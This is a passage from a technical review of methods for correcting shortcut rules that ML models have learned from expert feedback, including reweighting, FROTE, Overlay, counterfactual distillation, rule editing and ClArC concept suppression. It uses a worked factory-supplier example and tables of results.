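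2. CBDebug makes a copy of the pairs $(v_i, y_i)$ and shuffles the labels in the copy, which breaks any link between concept and label.
3. It trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs from original ones. If $\eta_i$ is the estimated probability that the pair $(v_i, y_i)$ comes from the shuffled copy, the sample's weight is $u_i = \eta_i/(1-\eta_i)$.

In the shuffled copy, a pair occurs with frequency $p(v)\,p(y)$, and in the original data with frequency $p(v,y)$. With copies of equal size and a perfect classifier, $u_i$ would equal $p(v)\,p(y)/p(v,y)$, the weight that makes a feature and a label independent. The classifier can estimate this ratio for several continuous scores at once, when counting groups would be impractical.

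For one user's marks on Waterbirds, the average weights were 7.1 for waterbirds on land (the exact weight is 14.7), 2.9 for landbirds on water (5.2), 1.1 for landbirds on land (0.78) and 0.6 for waterbirds on water (0.27). These weights correctly favor birds on the atypical background, but less strongly than the exact weights do, probably because the concept scores indicate the background imperfectly. After this weighting, about 88% of landbirds and 39% of waterbirds are on land, so a weaker correlation between bird type and background remains.

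CBDebug reduces it further by altering images. The method mostly picks samples with low weights, such as waterbirds on water, and blends pictures of marked concepts, such as bamboo, into them without changing their labels.

Six computer science graduate students acted as the experts. They marked concepts in two kinds of model: PIP-Net, which uses image patches as concepts, and Post-hoc CBM, which uses words. Besides Waterbirds, the experiments used MetaShift, in which the model tells cats from dogs and the misleading feature is whether the setting is indoors or outdoors.

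| Worst-group accuracy (%) | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal, ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Removal, retraining with weights | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| Full CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

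Removing concepts without retraining hurt Post-hoc CBM, which used only 10 to 30 concepts and had few left to use. Ordinary retraining let the model relearn the shortcut through other concepts. After users removed background concepts from the Waterbirds model, ordinary retraining led it to use "water" and "bamboo" instead, whereas the model retrained with CBDebug relied mostly on features of the birds.

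The averages make the gains look more certain than they are. On Waterbirds, results for Post-hoc CBM varied between sessions with a standard deviation of about 15 points, too much to rank the last two rows. Users also agreed on only about half of their marks for that model, compared with 98% for PIP-Net. When the language model GPT-3.5-turbo did the marking instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

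A mark applies to the whole task, so an expert can't use it to reject a concept for one class and keep it for another. It also doesn't specify a target rate. If the factory's engineer marked the supplier as unwanted, reweighting would push every supplier's weighted defect rate toward the overall rate of 4.8%. Supplier B's parts would pass, but the engineer couldn't specify the correct rate of 2%.

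## Changing labels, adding samples or correcting outputs from an expert's rule

The factory's engineer knows that the supplier rule is wrong and that Supplier B's parts now fail about 2% of the time, which could serve as a replacement rule. A developer can keep the existing model and apply the new rule by correcting its inputs or outputs, or build the rule into a new model by changing labels or adding samples before retraining.

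### Feedback rules and conflicts between experts

A feedback rule is an if-then statement from an expert about what the model should predict. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) represents it as a pair $(s, \pi)$. The clause $s$ is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "age below 29, single, income above 150,000". The distribution $\pi$ gives the probability of each label when those conditions hold. Most feedback rules are deterministic, meaning $\pi$ puts all the probability on one label. A probabilistic rule can express what the engineer knows: "if the supplier is B, 2% defective and 98% sound".

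The rule's coverage, $\text{cov}(s)$, depends on the clause and not on the labels, so the engineer's rule covers all 1,000 parts from supplier B, whether defective or sound.

Two rules conflict if some sample could satisfy both clauses and the distributions differ. Suppose a quality inspector at the factory adds the rule "if the part is cracked, predict defective". A cracked part from supplier B now falls under both rules, and Alkan and colleagues list three ways to resolve this:

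- Take the overlap out of both rules. The model then treats cracked parts from supplier B as it did before.
- Write a separate rule for the overlap that mixes the two distributions. An equal mixture predicts a 51% risk, which neither expert believes.
- Ask the experts to agree. This works best here, since the engineer never meant to accept cracked parts.

A feedback rule can also contradict the existing model and its data. Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, treat this as a problem of belief change, the branch of logic that studies how to add new information to a set of beliefs while giving up as little as possible. They call a set of rules consistent if any two rules that cover the same sample share at least one permitted label. They let feedback override existing knowledge when a developer is debugging a model, but allow for other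 priorities in other situations. If the model has learned an outdated rule, the feedback has to override even correctly recorded data.

### Overlay

Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, leave the trained model alone and put a correcting layer, Overlay, around it. In their example, a bank approves loans for applicants over 30 who earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. The bank then lowers the age limit to 26, but a model trained on its old decisions may keep rejecting people between the two limits. A filter that approved everyone under the new rule would also approve people whom the model had rejected for some other reason. Overlay avoids this by changing the input:

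1. The model makes a prediction, and a set of simple rules trained to imitate the model supplies an explanation, such as "age above 30, income above 50,000, master's degree: approve".
2. The expert edits the explanation, here by changing 30 to 26. Overlay stores the old rule, the new rule and a transformation that moves an input from one side of the old boundary to the other. In this case it sets the age of anyone between the two limits to 31.
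3. When a later applicant satisfies either rule and the model's prediction differs from the one the edited rule requires, Overlay applies the transformation and runs the model again.
4. Under a "soft constraint", the model's second prediction is final. Under a "hard constraint", the expert's label is final, whatever the model predicts.

With a soft constraint, a 28-year-old gets the decision the model would give a 31-year-old with the same file, which may still be a rejection for reasons other than age.

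A transformation suits the supplier rule well. It could replace supplier B's name with another supplier's, which would immediately lower the predicted risk from 30% to 2% without retraining the model or changing any record. A model that also used measurements could still reject a cracked part from supplier B, whereas the hard constraint "accept parts from supplier B" would let it through.

Daly and colleagues tested Overlay on four two-class datasets, using logistic regression. They simulated the expert with rules learned from the whole dataset, including the test samples, which probably inflates the results. Soft constraints improved accuracy between one retraining and the next, and usually beat hard constraints, except on tic-tac-toe, where strict rules determine the outcome. But when the model had trained on only 2% of the data, soft constraints soon fell behind a model that was learning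 from ten new labels at a time, while hard constraints quickly overtook it. A soft constraint relies on the model being right on the other side of the boundary, and a barely trained model often isn't. Daly and colleagues suggest that a growing gap between the two kinds of constraint could be a signal to retrain.

Other methods also correct a model's outputs without changing the model itself. *Efficient Constrained Graph Search for Post-hoc Error Correction in Binary Classifiers* (2024) searches for a short list of threshold conditions and reverses a frozen model's positive or negative predictions wherever those conditions hold. An older framework called patching, which Suzuki and colleagues discuss, trains a second model to take over in regions where the first one fails. Both methods learn from labeled examples of the model's errors, whereas Overlay needs only the expert's edit.

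Daly and colleagues themselves call Overlay a "patch" or "bandaid". *FROTE*, which all four also worked on, explains why patches become hard to maintain. Even one expert can produce a large number of rules, and the model and its patches together may become too complex to manage. The extra processing can also cause delays that matter in finance or spam filtering. After retraining, the new model's explanations may no longer match the rules that experts edited, so Overlay has to check the remaining stored rules one by one. The old rule also stays in the model, so any program that uses the model without the overlay gets the old behaviour.

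### How FROTE edits the training data

FROTE, short for "feedback rule-based oversampling technique", changes the data so that an ordinary training run produces a model that follows the feedback rules. It works with any training algorithm for tabular data. For a set $\mathcal{F}$ of rules with no conflicts or overlaps, it tries to minimise

$$J = \sum_{r\in\mathcal{F}} \Pr(X\in \text{cov}(s_r))\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\pi_r}\big[L_1(M(X),Y)\mid X\in\text{cov}(s_r)\big] \;+\; \Pr(X\notin \text{cov}(\mathcal{F}))\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_2(M(X),Y)\mid X\notin\text{cov}(\mathcal{F})\big]$$

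where $M$ is the retrained model and $L_1$ and $L_2$ measure its errors. Inside the coverage, $J$ compares the model's predictions with labels drawn from the expert's rule. Outside it, the comparison is with labels distributed as in the original data. If $L_1$ counts wrong predictions, one minus the expected loss under a rule is the probability that the model and the rule agree. Alkan and colleagues call this model-rule agreement. The procedure has five steps:

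1. The user decides what happens to covered training samples whose labels contradict the rule. FROTE can keep them, relabel them or drop them.
2. FROTE selects some covered samples as starting points, either at random or with a preference for samples near the model's decision boundary. If fewer than six samples satisfy a rule, it removes as few conditions as possible until enough qualify.
3. For each starting point $x_i$, it picks one of the five nearest neighbours, $x_j$, that satisfy the same rule. It then creates a synthetic sample at a random place between the two, $x_i + \omega(x_j - x_i)$, with $\omega$ between 0 and 1. For categories it takes the most common value among the neighbours. The new sample must satisfy the complete rule, even if step 2 relaxed it, and its label comes from $\pi$.
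4. FROTE adds the batch to the data, retrains the model and estimates $J$. If $J$ has fallen, the batch stays. Otherwise FROTE discards it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches a limit on training runs or on synthetic samples.

The interpolation comes from SMOTE, a standard technique that creates extra samples of a rare class. SMOTE gives each new sample the label of its starting point, which strengthens the existing boundary. FROTE instead labels new samples using the expert's rule, so it can move the boundary.

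### What the tests of FROTE found

Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight public datasets of 569 to 45,222 samples, using logistic regression, random forests and LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another. To simulate an expert, they extracted rules that explained a trained model and altered them at random, for example by reversing a comparison, changing a value or adding a condition. Each rule covered 5% to 25% of a dataset. In the main experiments, they first relabeled the samples that contradicted the rules, then measured what the synthetic samples added.

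FROTE's synthetic samples improved the combined score, $1-J$, for every dataset and model type. The gain was largest when no training sample satisfied the new rules, such as when a policy opens a product to people who could never apply before. Relabeling can't help in that case because there are no samples to relabel. Logistic regression gained the most but also needed the most synthetic data. On census records, with random starting points, FROTE added samples equal to 36% of the original data for logistic regression and 0.5% for a random forest.

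A second experiment compared FROTE with Overlay, using three rules at a time. The table gives the average change in the combined score for some of the pairings.

| Dataset and model | Overlay, soft | Overlay, hard | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | −0.008 | −0.237 | +0.030 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| Mushrooms, logistic regression | +0.001 | −0.158 | +0.014 |
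| Census records, logistic regression | −0.015 | −0.107 | +0.025 |
| Census records, random forest | +0.114 | −0.121 | +0.036 |
| Census records, LightGBM | +0.102 | −0.018 | +0.240 |

Alkan and colleagues conclude that FROTE beats both versions of Overlay on all datasets, but in their own figures, Overlay with soft constraints gained three times as much as FROTE for the random forest on census records.

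The large losses from hard constraints arose mostly outside the rules' coverage. On the breast cancer data with logistic regression, the F1 score there (which combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are right) fell by 0.313. This may be because Overlay gives the opposite label to any sample that satisfies the original rule but not the edited one. An expert who moves an age limit by a few years affects few samples, but a random alteration can affect many. The comparison therefore tested Overlay on much bigger changes than the small adjustments Daly and colleagues recommend it for.

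Inside the rule's coverage, the score measures how closely predictions match the simulated expert's rule, not whether following the rule leads to better decisions. Alkan and colleagues ran one test in which the expert was wrong and the data still followed the old pattern, using logistic regression and a training set with no samples under the rule. On the mushroom data, agreement with the true labels in the region covered by the rule rose by 0.173 when every synthetic sample got the expert's label, and by 0.249 when only 80% did. A less confident rule may therefore be safer, but results varied so much between runs that this is only weak evidence.

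Past a certain point, which depends on the model and the dataset, the accuracy lost elsewhere by adding synthetic samples outweighs the better agreement with the rules. Alkan and colleagues attribute this to too many samples of one class falling in a region that belongs to another. FROTE's check may detect the problem late because it gives agreement and outside accuracy equal weight while it runs. It does so because the share of future inputs that will fall under the rules is unknown. A rule that covers 5% of cases then counts as much as the other 95%. The loop also takes a lot of computation, with up to 200 training runs allowed per correction in the experiments, which is practical for small models on tables but not for a large network.

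### When relabeling falsifies a true record

Relabeling is reasonable in the loan example because the old label records the bank's decision. The bank rejected a 28-year-old but would approve the same person under its new policy, so the new label is now correct.

To bring supplier B's defect rate in the data down to 2%, the factory would have to falsely label 280 of the 300 defective parts as sound. A model whose only input is the supplier would then predict the right risk. But suppose the data also record visible cracks, which half of the 300 defective parts had and no sound part did. If the factory picks the 280 parts at random, only about 10 of the 150 cracked parts keep the label "defective". The retrained model would predict a 6.7% risk for a cracked part from supplier B, which is below the rejection limit of 10%, so the factory would start accepting cracked parts.

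Keeping the old labels and adding synthetic samples doesn't solve this. FROTE would build new parts from existing ones, so a part built from cracked neighbours would also be cracked. The engineer's rule would still give it a 98% chance of being labelled "sound". Because the old labels would remain, bringing supplier B's rate down to 10% would take 2,500 synthetic parts, and even 5,000, the most that the experiments' settings would allow, would leave it at 6.7%. A narrower rule, "if the supplier is B and the part is not cracked", would at least stop the model from learning that cracks are harmless.

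Alkan and colleagues accept that users may refuse to relabel or drop samples to protect data integrity. They recommend storing the original data, the feedback rules and the new dataset so that an auditor can trace each change. Keeping these records protects the factory's archive, but the model still trains on the false labels.

### Labeling near misses

Feedback rules suit tables better than images. For images, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation lets an expert correct a model by judging examples. Bender, Anders and colleagues developed it with researchers at the chemical company BASF for a toxicology task (*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, 2023). The model had to tell growing follicles from primordial ones in images of rat ovaries. The layers of cells around the egg distinguish the two types, but growing follicles are also usually bigger.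 *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which size alone gives the right answer for 1,235 of 1,507 follicles, or 82%.

Attribution maps showed that the model wasn't using the cell layers, but they didn't reveal what it used instead. Counterfactuals did. A counterfactual is an altered version of an input that makes the model change its prediction, and here the altered follicles had changed in size. The correction uses the same images:

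1. For each training image, a generative model produces an altered version that the classifier assigns to the other class. Changing pixels directly could reverse the prediction without any visible difference, so the search stays among realistic images. In the 2023 version it continues until the classifier is 80% confident, because a sample right on the boundary would hardly move it.
2. The expert compares the two images and decides whether the feature that really determines the class has changed.
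3. If it has, the altered image gets the label of the new class. If it hasn't, the image keeps the original label.
4. The developer adds the images to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process.

Suppose the generator enlarges a primordial follicle without adding a layer of cells, and the model then classifies it as growing. The expert rejects the change, and the image enters the training data as a large primordial follicle, a group with only 155 real examples. For step 3, the 2025 paper's pseudocode shows only these rejected images being added, but its text describes adding the accepted ones too.

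The developer also has to decide which round produced the best model. Ordinary validation accuracy is unreliable if the validation images contain the same misleading correlation. Bender and colleagues instead use "feedback accuracy", the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the expert accepts. It rises as the model relies more on the right feature.

The expert doesn't need to know in advance which feature misleads the model, and the method leaves real records unchanged. It can also add samples to a group that has none, which reweighting can't do. It takes a lot of attention, though, since an expert may have to judge thousands of pairs. The 2023 paper's shortcut is to group similar alterations on a map, so the expert can reject a whole cluster by drawing a box around it.

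Most of the experiments replaced the expert with a second model trained on data without the misleading correlation. As Bender and colleagues point out, a company with such data could train on it directly. The method came first on four of five datasets with this substitute. Human answers also helped in a test on simple synthetic squares, while random answers reduced the model to chance accuracy, so the benefit came from the answers and not just from having more images. The choice of image generator also matters, since none of the three older generators that Bender and colleagues tried on tissue images from different hospitals improved the model.

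The method assumes that the misleading feature never mattered, but the feature behind an outdated rule once did. Adapted to the factory's table, the method would change the supplier's name on a defective part from supplier B and keep the label "defective". Doing this for all 300 parts would attribute the faulty press's defects to the other suppliers and raise their defect rate in the table from 2% to 5.2%.

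### Editing the model's own rules

Some models, such as the one in which Caruana and colleagues rediscovered the asthma rule, are simple enough for an expert to change a rule directly. *GAM Changer* (2021) introduced an interactive tool for redrawing the curves of such models, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents the tool as a way for domain experts to align a model with their knowledge. Edits require no retraining. Users see an edit's effects as they make it and can undo it, but the developers acknowledge that someone could still make harmful edits.

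In *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning*, Yang (2024) gives the expert less power. The expert can reject a rule and name the variable that makes no sense, and the algorithm then searches the data for the best replacement rule without that variable. Yang tried this on intensive-care records from Leiden University Medical Center, using a five-rule model that predicts which patients will return within a week. The rules have no order, so removing one requires no changes to the others.

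One physician rejected two rules, and the model's AUC stayed at about 0.70 after each was replaced. But one replacement was almost the same as the original rule. The original identified 3,922 low-risk patients partly by how often staff measured their platelets on the first day. The new rule used the number of white blood cell measurements, covered 3,958 patients and gave the same readmission risk of 1.9%. If the physician objected because the number of blood tests doesn't indicate a patient's health, the same objection applies to the new rule.

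Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, made this kind of editing possible for neural networks with a system called CoExplain. It first trains a small decision tree to imitate the network. The user edits the tree, and CoExplain converts the result back into a network. A test such as $x_1 \ge \tau_1$ becomes two neurons, one for each outcome:

$$a_{\text{yes}} = \sigma(x_1 - \tau_1), \qquad a_{\text{no}} = \sigma(\tau_1 - x_1)$$

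where $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. Later layers combine the tests. "Both $p$ and $q$" becomes $\max(0,\, p+q-1)$, and "at least one of several paths" becomes the sum of the paths, capped at 1. Because the result is an ordinary network, training can improve it further. Users can let training adjust only the thresholds, or let it reorganise the tree with a penalty for moving too far from their version. The new network starts from the tree alone, however, so it has to relearn anything the old network knew that the tree left out.

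Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 participants, mostly students without relevant expertise, on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They trained the original model on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline rule derived from another part. This setup imitates an expert whose knowledge differs from the model's.

| | Reading the tree only | Editing by hand | Editing with CoExplain |
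|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing made the models fit the guideline better but the original data worse. The gain on the guideline data looks large, but the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant on that measure. The trade is worthwhile if the guideline describes how things are now, but the model gets worse if the user is mistaken, and CoExplain can't detect which is the case. Its suggested improvements offer some protection against this because they come from data. But participants accepted about 90% of the suggestions, and for an outdated rule, suggestions based on old data would tend to bring the rule back.

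Editing can also take less time than labeling. On the heart disease task, Chen and colleagues estimate that matching CoExplain's result by further training would require 148 newly labeled patients, or about 16 minutes of labeling at 6.6 seconds each. That rate is optimistic for a medical diagnosis. The advantage depends on how long an expert needs to judge a rule, and *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024) calculates how much longer judging a rule can take than labeling a sample before labeling alone becomes more effective.

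Language models have recently begun to do some of the editing. In *RuleChef* (2026), a language model reviews a set of human-editable rules and removes those that do more harm than good, including rules that only memorise strings from the training data. In *SemTree* (2026), a fixed judge model answers the question at each node of a decision tree, so a reviewer can trace a mistake to a particular node and repair it. A language model trained to make such repairs raised accuracy on development cases from 64.5% to 73.4% in one run and to 70.2% in another.

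*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tested whether such corrections carry over to new cases. The system turned simulated corrections on 299 clinical trial questions into 24 small programs and 72 stored queries. On 1,201 other questions, the share of correct values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. When the corrections came from only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had learned more than individual answers. It stores each rule with a record of its validation, and an expert can still reject the rule.

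## Suppressing a feature inside the network

An expert who rejects a rule can often name the feature behind it, such as the supplier, the background or a watermark. The developer can then leave the samples and labels unchanged and try to stop the model from using that feature.

### Deleting the column

The simplest way to try to suppress a feature in tabular data is to delete its column and retrain. The factory's one-feature model would then have no features left, so it would predict a 4.8% risk for every part, and supplier B's parts would pass. But a real table has other columns, and some of them usually contain the same information.

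Suppose the factory also records the bay where each part arrived. Bay 4 received 950 of supplier B's 1,000 parts and 450 of the other 9,000. The bay itself has no effect on quality.

| Bay | Parts | Defective | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay 4 | 1,400 | 294 | 21.0% |
| All others | 8,600 | 186 | 2.2% |

Without the supplier column, the model learns "if the part came through bay 4, predict a high risk of defect". Of the next 10,000 parts, the factory rejects all 1,400 that came through that bay. Every supplier's defect rate is now 2%, so 1,372 of the rejected parts are good, compared with 980 before the correction. Suppliers that had nothing to do with the faulty press made 441 of the 1,372.

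A proxy is a column that stands in for a deleted one. Several weak proxies can form a strong one when combined. Suppose 70% of supplier B's parts and 20% of everyone else's have a certain coating, and the same percentages come in a certain size of box, independently of the coating. Parts with the coating have a defect rate of 9.8%, just under the rejection limit, and so do parts in that box. Parts with both have a defect rate of 18%. An engineer who checked one column at a time would miss this combined effect.

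It can be better to keep the supplier column during training. Among supplier B's parts, those from bay 4 fail no more often than the rest, so the bay doesn't improve predictions once the supplier is included. The factory can then enter another supplier's name when it requests a prediction for one of supplier B's parts, as Overlay would, and get a risk of 2%. This isn't guaranteed with a flexible network, which may split the effect between the supplier and bay columns.

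### Penalising the use of an input

Images have no column to delete. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave every input in place but penalise the model for relying on the wrong ones. An expert sets $A_{nd}=1$ if input $d$, such as a pixel, shouldn't affect the prediction for sample $n$, and $A_{nd}=0$ otherwise. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\ln \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\ln \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i w_i^2$$

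where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is cross-entropy, and the last is an ordinary L2 penalty. The middle term contains the input gradient, which measures how quickly the log-probabilities change when an input changes slightly. It grows when the model relies on a marked input.

Ross and colleagues considered the opposite approach, requiring large gradients on the relevant inputs. However, even a good model has small gradients on those inputs when it makes a confident prediction, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. They preferred a penalty to removing inputs because an expert's marks may be imprecise. The marks can also differ from sample to sample, whereas deleting a column affects every sample.

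In one test, researchers put a small grey patch in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without patches. After the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, accuracy on the patched test images rose to the level for digits without patches.

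Another test shows why removing inputs from a finished model is risky. The researchers joined four flower measurements to a table of tumour measurements, so that either set could predict the label. A network trained on both was right 92% of the time, but only 81% of the time when the flower measurements were missing from the test data. Adding a penalty on those four inputs made accuracy almost the same whether or not they were present.

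Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing $\lambda_1$ when the validation data contain the same misleading pattern, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their tests, a value off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger one left the model no better than guessing.

The penalty doesn't solve the problem of proxies. Ross and colleagues made small images that two rules could classify perfectly, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Their network always learned the corner rule. When they penalised its use of the corners, it switched to the top-row rule and remained accurate. That is useful if the second rule is the right one, but in the factory the second rule would be the one about bay 4.

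Ross and colleagues also use this behaviour to search for alternatives when no expert has marked anything. They train a model, penalise the inputs with the largest gradients, train another, and continue until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then picks the model with the most sensible reasons. On the patched digits, one round was enough to restore normal accuracy, although some later models began to use the patches again. They suggest that accuracy stays high across rounds because real data are highly redundant, which is also why deleting a column so often fails.

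A small gradient doesn't prove that a model ignores an input, either. Suppose the factory codes supplier B as 1 and every other supplier as 0. A network could predict a 2% risk for any value below 0.4 and 30% for any value above 0.6. The gradient would be zero at both 0 and 1, so a gradient penalty would also be zero and the supplier rule would remain. Anders and colleagues similarly see no guarantee that a penalty on explanations corrects what the model uses, because earlier research had shown that someone can manipulate a model to produce arbitrary attribution maps without changing its predictions.

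### Finding a concept direction

Marking pixels also doesn't work for a feature that has no particular place in the image, such as brightness or a colour cast. The network's internal activations may separate such a feature better. At a chosen layer, each input $x$ produces a list of activations $a(x)$, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. If adding a watermark moves this point in roughly the same direction for every image, that direction represents the watermark. To find this direction, the expert only has to sort some samples by whether they have the feature.

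A common method trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets and uses its weights as the concept direction. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) found that these weights often don't point in the feature's true direction. For example, suppose the feature adds 1 to the first of two neurons, and both neurons also contain the same random noise. The best classifier subtracts the second neuron from the first, because this cancels the noise. Its direction is $(1,-1)$, but the feature's true direction is $(1,0)$.

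They recommend a simpler formula instead:

$$v \;\propto\; \sum_i \big(a(x_i)-\bar a\big)\,(t_i-\bar t)$$

Here $t_i$ is 1 if sample $i$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the bars denote averages. The result is parallel to the difference between the average activations of the two sets, which in the example is $(1,0)$.

To check the directions, Dreyer and colleagues added a known feature to images and recorded how the activations changed. In the image network VGG-16, the cosine similarity between this change and the estimated direction was above 0.9 for the simple formula and below 0.6 for the classifiers. Heatmaps showing where each direction was active in an image often looked equally convincing, so inspecting them wouldn't have revealed which directions were inaccurate.

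Delzer and Bender add that all the samples should come from the same class. If most images with the watermark show smiling people and most without it don't, the difference between the two sets is partly the smile.

### Projecting the direction out

Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced, inserts one calculation after the chosen layer:

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z)$$

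The direction $v$ has length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of samples without the feature. The product $v^{\top}(a-z)$ measures how far a sample's activation $a$ lies from this average along $v$. Subtracting this amount along $v$ gives every sample the same value in that direction and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. With $v=(1,0)$ and $z=(0.2,\,1)$, the activation $(3,\,1.5)$ becomes $(0.2,\,1.5)$.

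If the rest of the model is a logistic regression with weights $w$ and intercept $b$, the projection amounts to replacing these numbers with

$$w' = (I - v v^{\top})\,w, \qquad b' = b + (w^{\top}v)(v^{\top}z)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The factory's model can take this form, with one input that is 1 for supplier B and 0 for the others. Its intercept is −3.89, which corresponds to a 2% risk, and its weight is 3.04, which raises the risk to 30% for supplier B. The average of this input over the other suppliers' parts is 0, so $z=0$. The projection sets the weight to zero and keeps the intercept, and the model predicts 2% for every part.

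The choice of $z$ strongly affects the model's predictions. If the factory set $z$ to supplier B's value, 1, the model would predict 30% for everyone. A related method, A-ClArC, does use the average of the samples that have the feature, so it has to fine-tune the later layers afterwards to teach the model to predict without a signal that is now the same for every sample.

P-ClArC can work without fine-tuning, which avoids the risk of the model relearning the rule from the old labels. However, it can't set a target rate. It treats supplier B like the average of the other suppliers, which happens to be right after the repair but would be wrong if B's true rate were 5%. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method, applies the projection idea to language models.

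The main assumption is that every other feature lies in directions perpendicular to $v$. If a useful feature lies partly along $v$, the projection removes that part too. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' experiments, P-ClArC lowered an image network's accuracy on unaffected photographs of skin lesions from 84.2% to 19.7%.

### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

RR-ClArC, short for "Right Reason ClArC", combines a concept direction with the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons*. Dreyer and colleagues fine-tune the model with the loss

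$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\Big(\nabla_a\big[m\cdot\tilde f(a)\big]\cdot v\Big)^2$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and $m$ contains one number per class. The penalty grows when a small step along $v$ changes the class scores. The layers up to the chosen one have to stay fixed, because otherwise the feature could move to a different direction.

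If every entry of $m$ is 1, a step along $v$ that raises one class score by 3 and lowers another by 3 incurs no penalty, because the changes cancel. Drawing each entry at random as 1 or −1 for every sample avoids this, and it worked better in the experiments. The developer can also set $m$ to 1 for a single class and 0 for the rest. Dreyer and colleagues did this for a network that had learned to recognise a fish, the tench, by a timestamp in the photograph. The correction stopped the network from using the timestamp for tench without reducing its accuracy on related classes such as digital clocks. P-ClArC and A-ClArC made those classes harder to recognise.

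The experiments covered four image tasks. The researchers raised the brightness of hand X-rays from one age group, hid a message in the pixel values of one class of skin lesions, and added the timestamps to the tench photographs. The fourth correlation, between collars and hair that isn't blond, was already in the CelebA photographs. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy in percent, first on images with the misleading feature and then on ordinary test images.

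| | Bone age | Skin lesions | ImageNet | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 49.8 / 78.8 | 34.9 / 76.2 | 43.5 / 68.7 | 82.8 / 93.7 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 49.8 / 78.8 | 42.8 / 76.7 | 49.6 / 68.6 | 91.2 / 93.7 |
| P-ClArC | 77.4 / 78.9 | 49.0 / 75.1 | 62.6 / 68.3 | 60.8 / 56.6 |
| A-ClArC | 69.0 / 77.8 | 49.5 / 75.2 | 60.9 / 67.7 | 90.4 / 93.0 |
| RR-ClArC | 77.7 / 78.8 | 57.0 / 74.3 | 62.6 / 68.5 | 92.6 / 93.6 |

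RR-ClArC ranked first or tied for first on the affected images in all four tasks, and did so with two other network types as well. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 5.5 points. The pixel penalty didn't help with the change in brightness, because the expert would have to mark the whole X-ray. RR-ClArC lengthened training for VGG-16 by about 20%, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty.

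An outdated rule is a harder case for RR-ClArC, because fine-tuning uses the old labels. In the factory, strongly penalising the model's use of the supplier would have much the same effect as deleting the supplier column, because the old labels would push the model towards predicting the old average or using the bay as a proxy. None of these experiments involved a rule that had once been true.

### Correcting only when the feature is present

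P-ClArC changes the activations of every sample, including those without the unwanted feature. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues measured the effect of this in *Reactive Model Correction*. In a network that classifies skin lesions, the direction for light reflections was also active in clean images with pale skin or white patches, features that can be relevant to the diagnosis.

Their reactive version, R-ClArC, first runs the model normally and decides which unwanted features, if any, to suppress for this input. If $r(x)$ is the set of those features and $V$ is a matrix with their directions as columns, the corrected activations are

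$$h_r(a) = \begin{cases} a - V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}(a-z) & \text{if } r(x) \text{ isn't empty}\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The inverse matrix accounts for directions that aren't perpendicular to each other. The correction can depend on the predicted class, on a detector that recognises the feature, or on both. Suppose a network recognises horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. If the correction applies only when the network predicts "horse", the network can still use stripes to recognise zebras.

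The next table shows accuracy on clean images of skin lesions after the researchers suppressed three features that correlate with certain diagnoses: band-aids, pen marks and reflections.

| Accuracy on clean images (%) | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 83.3 | 79.5 | 85.3 |
| P-ClArC, always on | 61.0 | 63.8 | 51.5 |
| R-ClArC, by predicted class | 83.3 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
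| R-ClArC, by detector | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| R-ClArC, both conditions | 83.0 | 79.2 | 84.4 |

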